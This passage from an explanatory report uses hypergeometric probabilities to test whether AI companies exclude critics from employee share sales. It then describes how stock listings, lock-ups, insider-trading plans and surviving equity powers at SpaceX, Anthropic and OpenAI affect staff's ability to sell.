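Some critics will miss a sale by coincidence. Suppose a company has 600 holders (about the number who sold in OpenAI's October 2025 sale), 12 of them are known critics, and the company excludes 9 holders from a sale. If it chose the 9 at random, they would include an average of 9 × 12/600, or 0.18, critics.

The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of each possible result. It applies when someone draws a sample from a fixed group without putting anyone back. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k people from n. The probability that exactly k of the 9 excluded people are critics is:

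P(k) = C(12, k) × C(588, 9 − k) / C(600, 9)

The top line counts the ways to choose k of the 12 critics and fill the other places from the 588 remaining holders. The bottom line counts every possible group of 9. For no critics at all, the formula simplifies to a chain of nine fractions:

P(0) = 588/600 × 587/599 × … × 580/592 = 0.833

| Critics among the 9 excluded | Probability if the choice is random |
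|---|---|
| 0 | 83.3% |
| 1 | 15.5% |
| 2 | 1.2% |
| 3 or more | 0.05% |

At least one critic would therefore miss the sale about 17 per cent of the time. Over five such sales, with a new random choice each time, the chance that at least one critic is excluded rises to 60 per cent (1 − 0.833⁵), so one exclusion proves little by itself.

Random selection would exclude three or more critics in only about one in 2,000 sales. That result needs an explanation, but it does not mean there is a 99.95 per cent chance that the company retaliated. Companies don't choose people at random, and an ordinary rule may affect critics more than others. Suppose 60 of the 600 holders work for competitors, including 6 of the 12 critics, and the company chose all 9 exclusions from those 60. Random selection from that group would exclude three or more critics about 4 per cent of the time, which is about 80 times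 as often. The reviewer would then have to ask why the company targeted people who work for competitors.

The reviewer should settle the list of critics before looking at who was excluded. Almost anyone who has worked at an AI developer has complained about something, so a reviewer who searches the excluded people's old posts will probably find more critics among them than among everyone else.

The calculation also can't rule out retaliation, because deliberately excluding one critic produces the same count as excluding one by chance. The reviewer then has to examine the reasons for the exclusion and its timing. If a holder is on the draft list of 1 March, publishes an article on 3 March and is missing from the list of 5 March, those dates are better evidence of retaliation than the count. If the company had left the holder off every draft since January under a rule it applied to everyone,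 the exclusion would probably be innocent.

### What a stock market listing changes

A public listing largely ends a company's power to exclude a critic from share sales, because holders no longer need an invitation to sell. SpaceX's right of first refusal ended when it listed, as did its repurchase right under the 2024 plan.

Holders usually have to wait for a lock-up to end before they can sell all their shares. SpaceX's award agreements set a lock-up of 180 days, but the company planned to release shares in stages, according to BNN Bloomberg's *SpaceX to allow early share resale before usual six‑month lock-up*. Holders could sell up to 20 per cent after the first quarterly results, and another 10 per cent if the shares traded at least 30 per cent above the offer price. The company would release more on later dates, the last around 9 December 2026, although Elon Musk and some large investors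 agreed to wait 366 days.

Anthropic put current and former staff in the same group as its directors and officers, except founders. The group could sell no more than 10 per cent of its locked-up securities on the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). That was more even-handed than the tender Anthropic had planned in February for "some employees". MarketWatch reported that further releases of Anthropic shares begin on 15 December and continue over the next year.

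Waiting to sell can be expensive. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed two days later at $88.30, a fall of 21 per cent. But lock-up dates apply to whole groups, so a company can't easily use them to punish one person. The main exception is a waiver, since underwriters can often release particular holders early, so a log should include lock-up waivers too.

Rules against insider trading give a listed company another kind of control. AskFuzz reports that Anthropic may require staff to sell through plans that they set up in advance, citing a Reuters enquiry that the company had not immediately answered. Such plans could protect staff who know about unreleased models, but a company that can refuse a plan or tell a researcher that they know too much to trade can still delay that person's sale. SpaceX's 2024 equity plan partly protects former staff by pausing the time they have to exercise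 vested options while the company's insider trading policy would stop them from selling the shares, unless their award agreement provides otherwise. People whom SpaceX dismisses for Cause don't get this protection.

Several powers over equity survive a listing:

- A dismissed employee still loses unvested awards, and SpaceX's 2024 plan also ends vested options at once after a termination for Cause.
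- If SpaceX approves a leave of absence, its board or chief executive can decide, in their sole discretion, whether the leave interrupts the employee's service. Within the limits of the law, that decision could stop vesting.
- SpaceX's board can reduce an award that has not yet vested if the employee moves to part-time work.
- A contract can let a listed company demand back the proceeds of past share sales, as the car parts company LKQ did after its former plant manager joined a competitor.
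- Older awards may have different terms. The end of SpaceX's repurchase right under its 2024 plan does not show whether similar rights in the old xAI plans have ended.

SpaceX's standard award agreements give an end date for the repurchase right and the right of first refusal, but not for the rule that staff need the company's consent to transfer shares. A holder who breaks that rule can lose their shares. SpaceX has presumably lifted the restriction elsewhere, since staff could hardly sell on an exchange otherwise, but a former employee should confirm that it has before selling.

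OpenAI's staff will have to wait for any of these changes. In September, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) quoted Altman as calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public". By 1 December, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). At the pace of its last three sales, its next tender offer would come around June 2027, so staff may need one more invitation to sell their shares before they can sell on an exchange. If OpenAI publishes its equity plan and award agreements when it lists, as SpaceX did, holders will be able to check them for the promises OpenAI made in 2024.
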